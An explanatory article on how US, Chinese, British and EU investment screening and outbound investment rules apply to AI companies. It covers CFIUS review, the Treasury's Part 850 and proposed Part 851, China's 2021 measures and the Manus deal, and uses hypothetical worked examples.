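# Investment screening and the splitting of AI development into separate national ecosystems

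## The basic terms, and how the US and Chinese AI industries were connected

Investment screening is government review of cross-border investments, which the government can block, allow with conditions or undo on security grounds. Inbound screening covers foreign money entering a country, and outbound screening covers a country's own money or companies going abroad. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury Department, reviews inbound deals, and the Treasury runs a newer program for outbound ones. In China, an office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning body, runs the security review of foreign investment.

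Since 2018 both governments have used these powers on artificial intelligence (AI) companies and have restricted trade in the chips and materials needed for AI. The two countries lead the field, and their AI industries once shared many investors, suppliers and researchers. Some observers now describe a split (or bifurcated) AI ecosystem, in which two groups of countries build AI with largely separate capital, chips, models, researchers and rules. People disagree about how far the split has gone, how much of it screening caused, and whether it hinders or helps the two governments' efforts to cooperate on AI's dangers.

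American official documents from autumn 2026 use the term "super intelligence (SI)" for artificial intelligence. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) traces the usage to President Trump, who dislikes the word "AI". In the statements it quotes about an agreement the two governments reached that September, the White House used "SI incidents" and China's State Council used "AI incidents" to mean the same thing.

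### What goes into an advanced AI model

An advanced AI model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. Engineers train the program by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the program makes mistakes. Training the most advanced models takes capital, chips, data and researchers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A young company usually raises its first money from venture capital funds, which buy a stake, often take a board seat, and provide advice, contacts and a reputation that helps with hiring. Regulators care about these benefits as well as the money.

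Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Pre-training, the first stage, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them for weeks or months. Post-training, which refines the model for particular uses, needs less computation and much more human labor. Bengio and colleagues also found that recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model answers a question. A chip shortage therefore limits a country's ability both to build models and to run them.

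Much of the data comes from the open internet, so developers in either country can collect it. But each app's owner holds the records of what particular people do on it. Researchers hold much of the know-how themselves and take it with them when they change employers or countries.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. A chip that completed 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and a hundred thousand such chips running continuously would take between eleven and twelve days. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it measures only an input, and better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the models his company, Anthropic,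 released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations, and that some of these had advanced the frontier.

An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot recall copies once they have been downloaded. "Open source" is a stricter label that also concerns the code, the training data and the license. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Marina Yue Zhang, writing in The Diplomat (2025), described most American technology giants as closed and Beijing, short of the best chips, as pushing toward open weights.

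Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation lets followers catch up cheaply, but it cannot by itself push the frontier forward because it requires a stronger model to learn from. It also works on closed models, since customers can buy their outputs. Capabilities can therefore spread between countries without any cross-border investment or chip shipments.

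### The ties of 2015–2018

The fullest account of the old ties is *China’s Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh 2018), written for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. Brown and Singh, who considered the ties dangerous, found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of all US venture deals between 2015 and 2017, compared with an average of 6 percent for 2010–2015. These figures count every deal with a Chinese investor, so they do not give the Chinese share of the money. Chinese investors favored the same fields as American investors, including AI, robotics and self-driving vehicles.

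An investor could gain more influence over a company than the size of its stake suggested. Quixey, a Silicon Valley start-up, built technology for searching inside apps. The Chinese internet company Alibaba was a large investor in Quixey and one of its most important customers. According to Brown and Singh, Alibaba refused to pay for custom work and then used Quixey's shortage of cash to negotiate favorable financing terms.

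Between 2015 and 2021, 167 US investors, including the venture arms of Intel and Qualcomm, also joined funding deals for Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters' *US investors poured billions into Chinese AI firms*.

US and Chinese companies opened laboratories in each other's countries. Baidu, the Chinese search company, set up its Institute for Deep Learning in Silicon Valley in 2013 to compete with Google, Apple and Facebook for staff, and later hired Qi Lu, the architect of Microsoft's AI strategy, as its chief operating officer. Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer, put an initial $1 million into joint AI research with the University of California, Berkeley. Microsoft had run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, and Google announced an AI center there in December 2017.

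Students were the largest group of people connecting the two industries. Brown and Singh reported that 328,000 Chinese nationals were studying at American colleges and universities in 2016, a third of all foreign students. Foreigners made up 53 percent of doctoral candidates in computer science, and about half of those foreigners were Chinese. Brown and Singh expected nearly all of these Chinese students to take their skills home because they had no visas to stay. Later evidence casts doubt on that forecast. Zhang wrote in 2025 that Chinese nationals made up roughly half of the world's AI researchers, while the United States still hosted most of the elite ones.

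Hardware and software connected the two industries more closely than money did. Chinese developers bought American chips, and programmers in both countries built models with the same free tools, such as Google's TensorFlow. An early sign of substitution came in 2016, when China introduced the Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which used Chinese processors instead of the Intel ones in its predecessor. But the two countries continued to depend on each other. According to Emmie Hine's *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the American company Nvidia had 92 percent of the GPU market in 2025, while China did about 70 percent of the mining and 90 percent of the processing of rare earths, which the electronics industry needs.

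Brown and Singh treated investment, laboratories and student exchange as parts of one Chinese campaign, alongside espionage and cyber theft. They conceded that they had too few examples to show a standard set of tactics, and much of what they described was legal commerce or ordinary study. Their legal point is better supported. The US government did not then monitor or restrict venture investment, and CFIUS could act only where a foreign buyer gained control of a company, which most venture investors never do.

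### One company, four instruments

Northlight, a hypothetical company in California, makes AI software for reading satellite images. A government that worries about Northlight and China has four policy tools, each acting on something different.

Investment screening regulates who can own or invest in a company. If a Chinese fund offers to buy a fifth of Northlight and wants a seat on the board, the US government can block the deal or allow it on condition that the fund never sees the source code. Investment screening doesn't stop Northlight from selling its software to Chinese customers. Outbound screening applies to American investors. A New York fund that wants a stake in Northlight's rival in Shenzhen either has to report the investment to the Treasury or is barred from making it.

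Forced divestiture applies to a business that the owner already holds. If a Chinese parent company had owned Northlight for six years, a government order, or a law with the same effect, could make it sell the business or give it up, as the US law on TikTok did to its Chinese owner, ByteDance. Unwinding goes further and returns the parties to where they stood before a completed deal. China demanded this after the American company Meta bought Manus, a developer of AI agents. In practice, both measures overlap with screening, because a screening body that reviews a deal late may order a sale or an unwinding.

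Export controls are rules on which goods, software and know-how may leave a country, whoever owns the companies involved. If Northlight wants to ship a server full of advanced GPUs to Shanghai, it needs a license, even if all its shareholders are American. US law also treats giving controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, wherever it happens, so briefing a Chinese engineer in Northlight's own office can require a license. Brown and Singh saw two weaknesses in these controls. Most controls name products, and a start-up may not have a product yet. Getting allies to adopt the same control can also take up to three years, and the attempt may fail.

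Sanctions apply to named parties. If Washington imposes full sanctions on one of Northlight's customers, a surveillance company in Hangzhou, Northlight must stop all business with that company, whether or not it involves AI. Another surveillance company can remain a lawful customer if it is not on any list. A single statute can contain more than one type of restriction. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) of December 2025 restricts American investment by type of technology. As the law firm Latham & Watkins points out, it also authorizes but does not require the president to sanction particular firms in China's defense and surveillance sectors.

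None of these instruments easily reaches a model that Northlight posts on the internet for anyone to download.

### The reasons governments give, and the main complaint

Access to data is the reason for screening investments that ordinary technology users encounter most often. An app's owner holds its users' records, and the owner's government may be able to demand them. Brown and Singh cited China's 2015 anti-terrorism law, which requires telecommunications and internet companies to give state security agents technical access and help with decryption. American officials relied heavily on this concern in their case against TikTok.

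A second concern is the transfer of know-how. An early investor sees a technology as it develops, so Brown and Singh feared that China would gain experience with new inventions at the same rate as the United States. They also warned that a start-up with Chinese shareholders may become off-limits to the Pentagon as a supplier. With outbound investment, the concern is that the investor will pass know-how to the company. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), which proposes a new outbound rule, cites the "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investment and help companies succeed.

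Military use comes up in nearly every official text. The same model can sort holiday photographs or pick out targets, and Congress justified the COINS Act by citing foreign adversaries' military modernization, surveillance and human rights abuses. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, who holds that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as technology transfers can.

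Governments also fear dependence on a rival's supplies. Brown and Singh warned that Chinese industry controlled a significant share of the older chips that keep American military aircraft in service. Beijing has made a similar argument about newer chips. In 2025 it alleged that it might be possible to track Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, or switch it off remotely. Nvidia denied this.

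Critics complain that "security" has been stretched to cover commercial rivalry, and American officials have given them evidence. Brown and Singh themselves listed China's growing share of world markets alongside its weapons programs and urged Washington to protect "economic capacity" as well as technological superiority. Hine quotes President Trump calling unchallenged technological dominance a "national security imperative". By that standard, any strong foreign competitor is a threat. The strongest evidence comes from chip sales. Washington restricted sales of the H20 chip, then allowed them again in 2025 as part of a trade deal in which China eased its limits on rare earths. Zhang reports that in August 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia and AMD, another American chipmaker, sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, though such a payment would not reduce any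 security risk the chips pose.

Defenders can reply that AI does not divide neatly into civilian and military uses, and that a government may bargain over lesser chips while holding firm elsewhere. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal gives this reply some support. Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud, in Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, read its broad prohibitions as a sign that technological competition will set hard limits on Trump's deal-making. But critics object to that same breadth. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) says the proposal would bar American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, which must include many with no military customers. Segal (2017), a China specialist who testified to Congress before most of these measures existed, offered a test that is still useful,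 which is to block the flow of critical technology to potential adversaries "while not inflicting self-harm". The critics' complaint is strongest against the chip bargains and weaker against rules on personal data, where the danger does not depend on who is winning the market.

### Main events, 2018 to December 2026

The US Treasury Department gives the dates of the American outbound measures; the list sets them among the other main events.

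- August 2018: Congress extends CFIUS's reach to some investments that fall short of control.
- January 2021: China's current rules for the security review of foreign investment take effect.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- 9 August 2023: President Biden orders the first US outbound screening program.
- April 2024: Congress passes the law that requires ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the US market.
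- 2 January 2025: Part 850, the Treasury's outbound rule, takes effect.
- 18 December 2025: The COINS Act gives outbound screening its own statute.
- April 2026: China orders the unwinding of Meta's purchase of Manus.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.
- October 2026: The Treasury proposes Part 851, a broader outbound rule, with comments due by 7 December.

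## Screening of incoming investment

CFIUS was created in 1975 and for most of its history dealt with takeovers. Its members are the Departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and two offices within the Executive Office of the President. The committee may consider only national security, so other agencies handle concerns about lost jobs and weaker competition.

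### One deal in front of CFIUS

Suppose a Chinese fund agrees to buy a fifth of Northlight, a satellite-image company, and take a seat on its board. Its lawyers must first choose between filing a declaration and filing a notice with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). A notice is the full filing, while a declaration is a short one that CFIUS must answer within 30 days. According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), a declaration suits deals that raise limited security concerns. CFIUS reported that it cleared 92 of the 140 declarations it assessed in 2025 and requested a notice for 36, so a Chinese buyer of AI software would probably save time by starting with the notice.

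The companies send a draft, the committee comments on it, and a 45-day review starts once the committee accepts the final version. The agencies analyze the risk in three parts. The threat is what the investor, or a government with power over it, intends and is able to do. The vulnerability is whatever they could exploit in the business, in this case its source code and its list of defense customers. The consequence is the damage that would result, for instance if the Chinese military learned which objects Northlight's software fails to detect. An executive order of September 2022 also directs the committee to consider the effect on American leadership in certain technologies, including AI.

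If doubts remain, the committee opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. In 2025, 114 of 207 notices reached this stage. The two sides then usually negotiate a mitigation agreement, a contract that lets the deal proceed on conditions. Northlight might have to keep its source code from the fund, store its data in the United States and appoint a government-approved security officer. Agencies then check compliance through reports, inspections and outside audits. The committee cleared 15 of the 2025 notices on such terms.

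If no conditions would resolve its security concerns, the committee can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision. Presidents made nine decisions on the notices filed between 2016 and 2025. Most companies facing security objections abandon their deals before the president decides, as seven did in 2025.

One notice can therefore take 120 days at most, but companies that need longer can withdraw and file again, which restarts the review period. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that 18 percent of notices were withdrawn and refiled in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025. The review period also pauses during government shutdowns, so the official durations understate the real wait.

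A cleared deal gets a "safe harbor," meaning the government will not reopen it unless the companies misled the committee or seriously broke their agreement. An unfiled deal has no such protection, and HSF Kramer notes that the committee's power to call it in never expires. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes a recent rule that strengthened this power by letting the committee demand information about unfiled deals from outsiders as well as the parties, by subpoena if necessary. The maximum fine for certain violations rose from the greater of $250,000 and the value of the deal to the greatest of $5 million, the value of the deal and the value of the investor's stake.

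### What the 2018 reform added

Before 2018 the Northlight deal might have escaped review, because a fifth of the shares and one board seat often give no control. Brown and Singh identified this gap in January 2018. That August, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) closed much of it by extending CFIUS's reach to minority stakes in "TID" businesses, which deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

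A minority stake in such a business falls under review if it brings any one of three rights:

- access to technical information that the company has not made public;
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate someone to it, or the right to send an observer;
- a say, other than by voting shares, in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

The rules set no minimum ownership percentage. They cover an investor with a 2 percent stake if it has the right to see the source code, but usually not one with 8 percent and no special rights.

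FIRRMA also made some filings compulsory, and the full rules took effect in February 2020. Parties must notify the government of certain deals involving critical technologies, and of deals in which an investor with substantial foreign-government ownership acquires a substantial interest in a TID business. Of the 140 declarations in 2025, 51 fell under these requirements.

For AI, whether an investor must file depends largely on the definition of "critical technologies", which relies heavily on export-control lists. If Northlight needs a license to send its software to China, the fund must file. An investment in a start-up with an unlisted training method may not require a filing, even though the start-up's secrets could be worth more. The committee can still review the deal if it learns of it.

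### Chinese investors in the figures, and a fast track for others

Chinese investors, including those from Hong Kong, filed 33 notices and only five declarations in 2025. They filed more notices than investors from any other country; Japan came second with 23. Over 2023–2025, Chinese investors filed 92 notices, and most of those that did not concern real estate were in finance, information and services. The committee's industry codes have no category for AI, so people outside the committee cannot count the AI deals.

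The 33 Chinese notices overstate the number of deals, because each refiling counts as another notice. When CFIUS counted each transaction once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked highest. Canadian investors filed only 15 notices, so the Chinese notices probably represent no more than about 15 separate deals. If so, Chinese investors must have refiled far more often than others, which is consistent with a process that is harder for them.

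Their success rate is unknown because the committee publishes outcomes for all countries together. In 2025 companies withdrew 61 notices, refiled 51 of them and abandoned the other ten deals. The figures also don't include investors who never tried.

Investors from friendly countries are getting easier treatment. FIRRMA's regulations already exempt many investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom from the rules on minority stakes and compulsory filing, though not from review of takeovers. President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 went further. According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), it called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and encouragement for allied investors who "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries".

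The resulting Known Investor Program lets frequent investors submit information about themselves before they have a deal to file. The Treasury started a pilot in 2025, and the full program should begin in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). Under the criteria in Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, members would need a clean record with CFIUS and limited ties to adversary countries in their ownership, management, staff and supply chains. A Gulf or Singaporean fund that wants quick access to American AI companies would have a reason to drop Chinese partners even in deals that CFIUS doesn't review.

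### China's review under the 2021 measures

China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures took effect in January 2021. The NDRC runs the reviews and leads the system jointly with the Ministry of Commerce, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a guide by a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe.

Investors must file before they invest in military industries or near military sites, whatever the size of the stake. In a second group of sectors, they must file only if they gain actual control. This group includes energy, infrastructure, finance, "important" information technology and internet services, and "key technologies". AI is not named, but it fits easily into the last two categories. Control is defined broadly to include holding more than half the shares or having any power to materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

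The office can clear a deal, clear it on conditions or prohibit it. If the deal has already closed, it can order a sale or an unwinding. In April 2026 it used this power against Meta's purchase of Manus, probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in China's AI sector.

Outsiders learn very little about the reasons for China's decisions. Zhou's list of reasons (technology exports, data, an apparent attempt to evade review by moving to Singapore) is his own inference, which he hedges with words such as "appears" and "likely". China also publishes no regular counterpart to the CFIUS annual report. An American fund considering a Chinese AI company can read the measures but has almost no record of past decisions to help it predict the next one.

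### The British and European regimes

The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 took effect in January 2022. It requires buyers to notify the government when their stake in a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, passes 25, 50 or 75 percent. As first written, the definition of AI covered its use for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics and for cybersecurity. In July 2025 the government began consulting on changes to the list, including the AI entry. The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, and a deal made without a required notification is legally void.

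In the European Union (EU), national governments screen foreign investment. According to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, 26 of the 27 already had a screening system when the EU revised its common rules, and Cyprus was due to follow in April 2026. But the systems differed, and an investor could enter the single market through the most lenient country. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) sets a common minimum. Every member state must require authorization before a foreign investor takes an influential stake in a company that researches or develops certain AI technologies. Mondaq, drawing on the European Commission's press releases, describes these as general-purpose AI with relevance to space or defense.

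The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026), but applies only from January 2028. It also covers foreign investors who buy through a European subsidiary. The Commission can issue an opinion on a deal that raises concerns in more than one country. The host country must consider the opinion but may reject it.

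Unlike American policy, the regulation forbids discrimination between non-EU countries, so an American company buying a European AI laboratory would need authorization just as a Chinese one would. Screeners may still consider whether an investor is likely to pursue a foreign government's aims, and this will more often count against Chinese state-backed buyers.

| Regime | First stage | Longer stage | Reach after closing |
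|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45 days | 45 days, plus 15 in rare cases; then 15 for the president | No time limit for unfiled deals |
| China | 15 business days, then 30 | 60 business days, extendable | Can order a sale or unwinding |
| United Kingdom | 30 working days | 30 working days, plus 45 | Generally five years, and six months from learning of the deal |
| EU minimum | 45 days | No common limit | At least 24 months for deals that wrongly went unfiled |

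### Hard cases

Screening laws assume that influence comes with ownership. Three kinds of deal strain that assumption.

A Chinese company buys 5 percent of Northlight and sends an observer to board meetings. The observer can't vote but hears about products, customers and problems. The United States can review the stake if Northlight is a TID business, because FIRRMA covers observer rights in such businesses. Britain requires notification only above 25 percent, although ministers can call in a smaller stake that brings material influence. The European Union excludes purely financial holdings and looks for "effective participation" in management or control, and it treats significant board representation as one sign of this. A nonvoting observer with a 5 percent stake would probably not meet that test. It would probably also fail China's control test unless other ties gave the investor real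 leverage.

In the second case, an American venture fund invests in Northlight, but a Chinese insurer supplied 30 percent of the fund's money. The insurer is a limited partner, meaning it provides capital that a general partner manages. US rules generally exempt the insurer's indirect stake if the general partner is not foreign and the insurer can neither control the fund's decisions nor see Northlight's unpublished technical information. The insurer loses the exemption if it can dismiss the general partner on its own. The test is sensible, but applying it requires reading private fund contracts, and the committee may ask for the names of limited partners even when the fund has promised to keep them secret.

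Longer ownership chains are harder to trace. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a case in which one German pharmaceutical company proposed to buy another. CFIUS flagged the deal because the target had American operations and a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer. The new EU regulation addresses the same problem by defining the beneficial owner to include the people on whose behalf someone invests.

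Investment screening is hardest to apply to AI when a buyer takes data and staff without buying shares, because much of an AI company's value lies in its people and files. Such deals already happen inside the United States. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and licensed its models without buying the company. If a Chinese buyer took Northlight's engineers, code and customer contracts together, CFIUS could treat the deal as the purchase of a US business. If the buyer only hired the engineers, it would not be acquiring a business, and the government would have to rely on export controls on what they know. Sales of data alone fall under a separate rule, which since April 2025 has barred American companies from selling bulk sensitive personal data to Chinese buyers.

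British law goes further because it covers assets, including intellectual property. In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, even though the deal involved no shares. China's measures also cover purchases of assets and investment "through other means". The EU's common definition fits such deals poorly because it requires participation in the management or control of the target, and a company that buys files and hires staff takes no part in the target's management. Tighter rules on share purchases make buying assets and hiring staff more attractive.

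### Secrecy and appeals

Investors and their lawyers complain that they can't see the case against them and have little chance of overturning a decision. US law bars courts from reviewing the president's findings, and the main exception concerns procedure. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but the court did not review the president's security judgment. This protection does little for a company that withdraws before a decision. China offers investors less protection, since its foreign investment law makes security-review decisions final.

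The American government replies that secrecy partly protects the companies. The law requires CFIUS to keep their submissions confidential, including the fact that they filed. Some evidence comes from intelligence sources that disclosure would expose. Congress receives a classified version of the annual report, so elected officials can check the committee's work. In the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025*, Chris Pilkerton, the assistant secretary in charge, also promised more efficiency and transparency.

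These arguments justify hiding trade secrets and intelligence, but they don't explain why the committee publishes no anonymous summaries of its reasoning, or outcomes by investor country, which would help investors predict decisions without exposing anyone. The European regulation suggests that security screening can be more open. It requires authorities to hear the parties before imposing conditions or a ban, and gives the parties a right to an effective remedy in court. How much that right protects them will depend on how closely judges review the decisions. In 2024 the English High Court gave ministers wide latitude on what counts as a security risk when it rejected a challenge by the investment group LetterOne to an order to sell a broadband company.

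## Screening of outgoing investment

American investors decide for themselves whether the Treasury's outbound investment rule bans a deal, requires them to report it, or does neither, and the Treasury can penalize them later if they get it wrong. No committee clears deals in advance. The rule now in force is Part 850. Its proposed replacement, Part 851, would ban most new private American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI. China has controlled outgoing money for much longer and has recently added to its rules.

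### From an emergency order to a statute

President Biden's executive order of August 2023 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the Treasury proposed detailed rules in June 2024 and issued the final version, Part 850, that October. It took effect on 2 January 2025, and its only "country of concern" is China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

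An emergency order is a fragile basis for a permanent program because any president can revoke it, and the emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, some members of Congress had raised concerns about outgoing investment since 2016, and in December 2025 the COINS Act put the program into law. Congress named five sectors: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The Treasury can add others after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment, and it has already proposed adding biotechnology.

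The Act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the list of countries. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) expected this to have little effect, because sanctions already kept most American money out of those countries. That judgment is now somewhat out of date. Wiseman and Tang report that President Trump waived sanctions on Russia after a diesel deal, days before the Treasury published a proposal that includes Russia.

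The Treasury released Part 851 on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), the new rule would not be retroactive, and Part 850 stays in force until the Treasury finishes the new rule. A fund that bought into a Chinese AI company in 2025 could therefore keep its shares, but a purchase in the company's next funding round would come under the new rule.

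### Who must comply

Part 850 binds "US persons", which includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under American law, and anyone who is in the United States. An American parent company must also report a foreign subsidiary's deal if it would have had to report the same deal itself, and must take all reasonable steps to stop its foreign subsidiaries from making banned deals. An American who holds a senior job at a foreign fund may not knowingly direct a deal that the rule would forbid an American to make. The usual solution is recusal, in which the American partner of a London fund, for example, takes no part in the decision.

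Part 851 would make recusal more complicated. According to Rhodium Group, American executives at foreign companies would also have to personally notify the Treasury of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. A foreign fund might therefore prefer to keep Americans off its China team altogether.

Part 850 applies to purchases of shares, loans that convert into shares, joint ventures, new subsidiaries, and some commitments to foreign funds that are likely to invest in the listed sectors. It exempts publicly traded shares, so an American can still buy stock in a listed Chinese AI company. It also exempts a limited partner that commits no more than $2 million to a fund, or that obtains a binding promise that the fund won't use the partner's money for covered deals. These exemptions fit the theory behind the program, because people who buy listed shares or invest passively through a fund seldom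 help to run the company.

Published accounts of Part 851 differ on whether it covers very small deals. Wiseman and Tang report that it would apply only to investments above $50,000. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment* (2026), an article on a trade site for the brain-implant industry, finds no small-deal exemption for direct investments. The difference matters to individual "angel" investors but hardly at all to venture funds.

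### Which companies count as Chinese

The rule calls its targets "covered foreign persons". Under Part 850, a company usually qualifies if it does covered work, such as developing certain AI systems, and has one of these links to China:

- it is organized under Chinese law, or has its headquarters or principal place of business in China;
- Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power.

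A third test covers parent companies elsewhere. A Cayman Islands holding company, for example, is covered if it has a stake in a Chinese AI developer and such businesses account for more than half of its revenue, income or spending. Skadden notes that the COINS Act replaces this financial test with a rule based on 50 percent direct or indirect ownership.

That change alone would have narrowed the program, but Part 851 widens it again. Rhodium Group found that the proposal covers any entity whose management a Chinese person can direct "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". A company's principal place of business would include where it carries on its main activities, regardless of its stated headquarters. Read literally, the management test could cover a Toronto start-up whose chief executive is a Chinese citizen, even if every shareholder is Canadian.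 As drafted, a founder's nationality can matter more than the location of the business, though the final rule may narrow this.

### Which AI deals are banned

Part 850 treats almost any software that runs on a trained model as an AI system. The tests in US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the final rule of 2024, then sort those systems by use and by training compute. The rule bans investment in a covered company that develops an AI system meeting any of these conditions:

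- the system is designed exclusively for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or the company intends it for such use;
- its training took more than 10^25 operations;
- its training took more than 10^24 operations and relied mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes.

Investors may fund a company whose systems fall below those lines, but must report the deal to the Treasury if the system meets any of these:

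- its design suits it to military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use among other purposes;
- the company intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a computer system) or the control of robots;
- its training took more than 10^23 operations.

The report is due within 30 days after the deal closes, so it gives the Treasury information but no chance to object beforehand. If a deal turns out to be banned, the Treasury can order the investor to sell.

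A hundred thousand chips that each complete 10^15 operations a second would pass the reporting threshold in about 17 minutes and the threshold for the general ban in about 28 hours. The thresholds looked harder to reach when the Treasury chose them, but leading Chinese developers soon showed that a model could be important without crossing the upper one. Outside estimates put the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, at about 3 × 10^24 operations. On that estimate, an American fund that bought a stake in DeepSeek a month later would only have had to report it, provided the company did not intend its models for military or surveillance customers.

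Part 851 drops the tests. According to WilmerHale, a single ban on funding covered companies that develop any AI system would replace the old tiers. Rhodium Group says this would include industrial robots, autonomous vehicles, drones and agent software, which carries out multistep tasks for a user. There would no longer be a middle group of AI deals that an investor could make and then report.

Rhodium Group attributes the change to the technology moving too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models. This is a good reason to distrust compute thresholds, and Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's models support it. It is a weaker reason to drop the end-use tests, because a system can be used for targeting however little computation it took to train. The Treasury could have kept those tests and replaced only the thresholds.

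A defender of a flat ban would answer that end use is difficult to establish from outside, because a Chinese start-up has an incentive to tell an American investor only about its model's civilian uses. Under a flat ban, the Treasury does not have to investigate end use, but the rule treats a company selling homework software the same as one selling drone guidance.

The proposal also covers much of the hardware that AI data centers need. It would ban investment in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and in several kinds of optical components that connect servers. Investors would have to report deals involving almost every other kind of chip. The proposal would ban those deals too if the target or an affiliate appeared on certain government lists, including the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies.

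### One investment under both versions

Suppose an American venture fund wants to invest $5 million in a company in Singapore. The company's founders, both Chinese citizens, started it in Wuhan and later moved the headquarters. It sells an agent that books travel, fills in spreadsheets and writes reports. The agent runs on a large model that another firm trained.

The fund is a US person and is buying unlisted shares, so both versions of the rule apply to it. Its lawyers would next look at ownership under Part 850. If the founders and their Chinese backers hold 55 percent of the company, it counts as Chinese despite its address. If they hold 45 percent, it probably doesn't, unless most of the work still happens in Wuhan and the lawyers conclude that its principal place of business is there.

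They would then examine the product. An office agent has no military purpose and controls no robots, so the only remaining test is training compute. The start-up may only have fine-tuned the other firm's model, using far fewer than 10^23 operations, while training the underlying model may have taken more than 10^25. The fund has nothing to report if only the start-up's own computation counts, but the rule forbids the deal if the underlying model's training counts too. An investor unsure which reading applies would want written advice, and a cautious one might abandon the deal.

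The analysis would be much shorter under Part 851. Two Chinese citizens direct the company, so it would count as Chinese regardless of how much of it they own. Agent software is an AI system, so the fund couldn't invest. The table assumes that Chinese holders own 55 percent of the company, except in the last row, and that only the start-up's own computation counts under Part 850.

| The company | Part 850 | Part 851 as proposed |
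|---|---|---|
| Sells an office agent | No report | Banned |
| Sells an agent that tests networks for weaknesses | Report within 30 days | Banned |
| Sells an agent that picks targets for an army | Banned | Banned |
| Sells an office agent, but the founders are now Singaporean and the owners, managers and main activities are outside China | No report | No report |

The last row shows how a company could still qualify for American money under the new rule. Its founders would have to give up their Wuhan office and either their citizenship or their control of the company.

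### Benchmark's stake in Manus

The example closely resembles a real investment. In April 2025 the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus, whose agent ran on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. The company behind Manus had started in China. Semafor, a news site, reported the following month that the Treasury was examining the deal. According to that report, Benchmark's lawyers had cleared the investment, partly because Manus did not train its own models.

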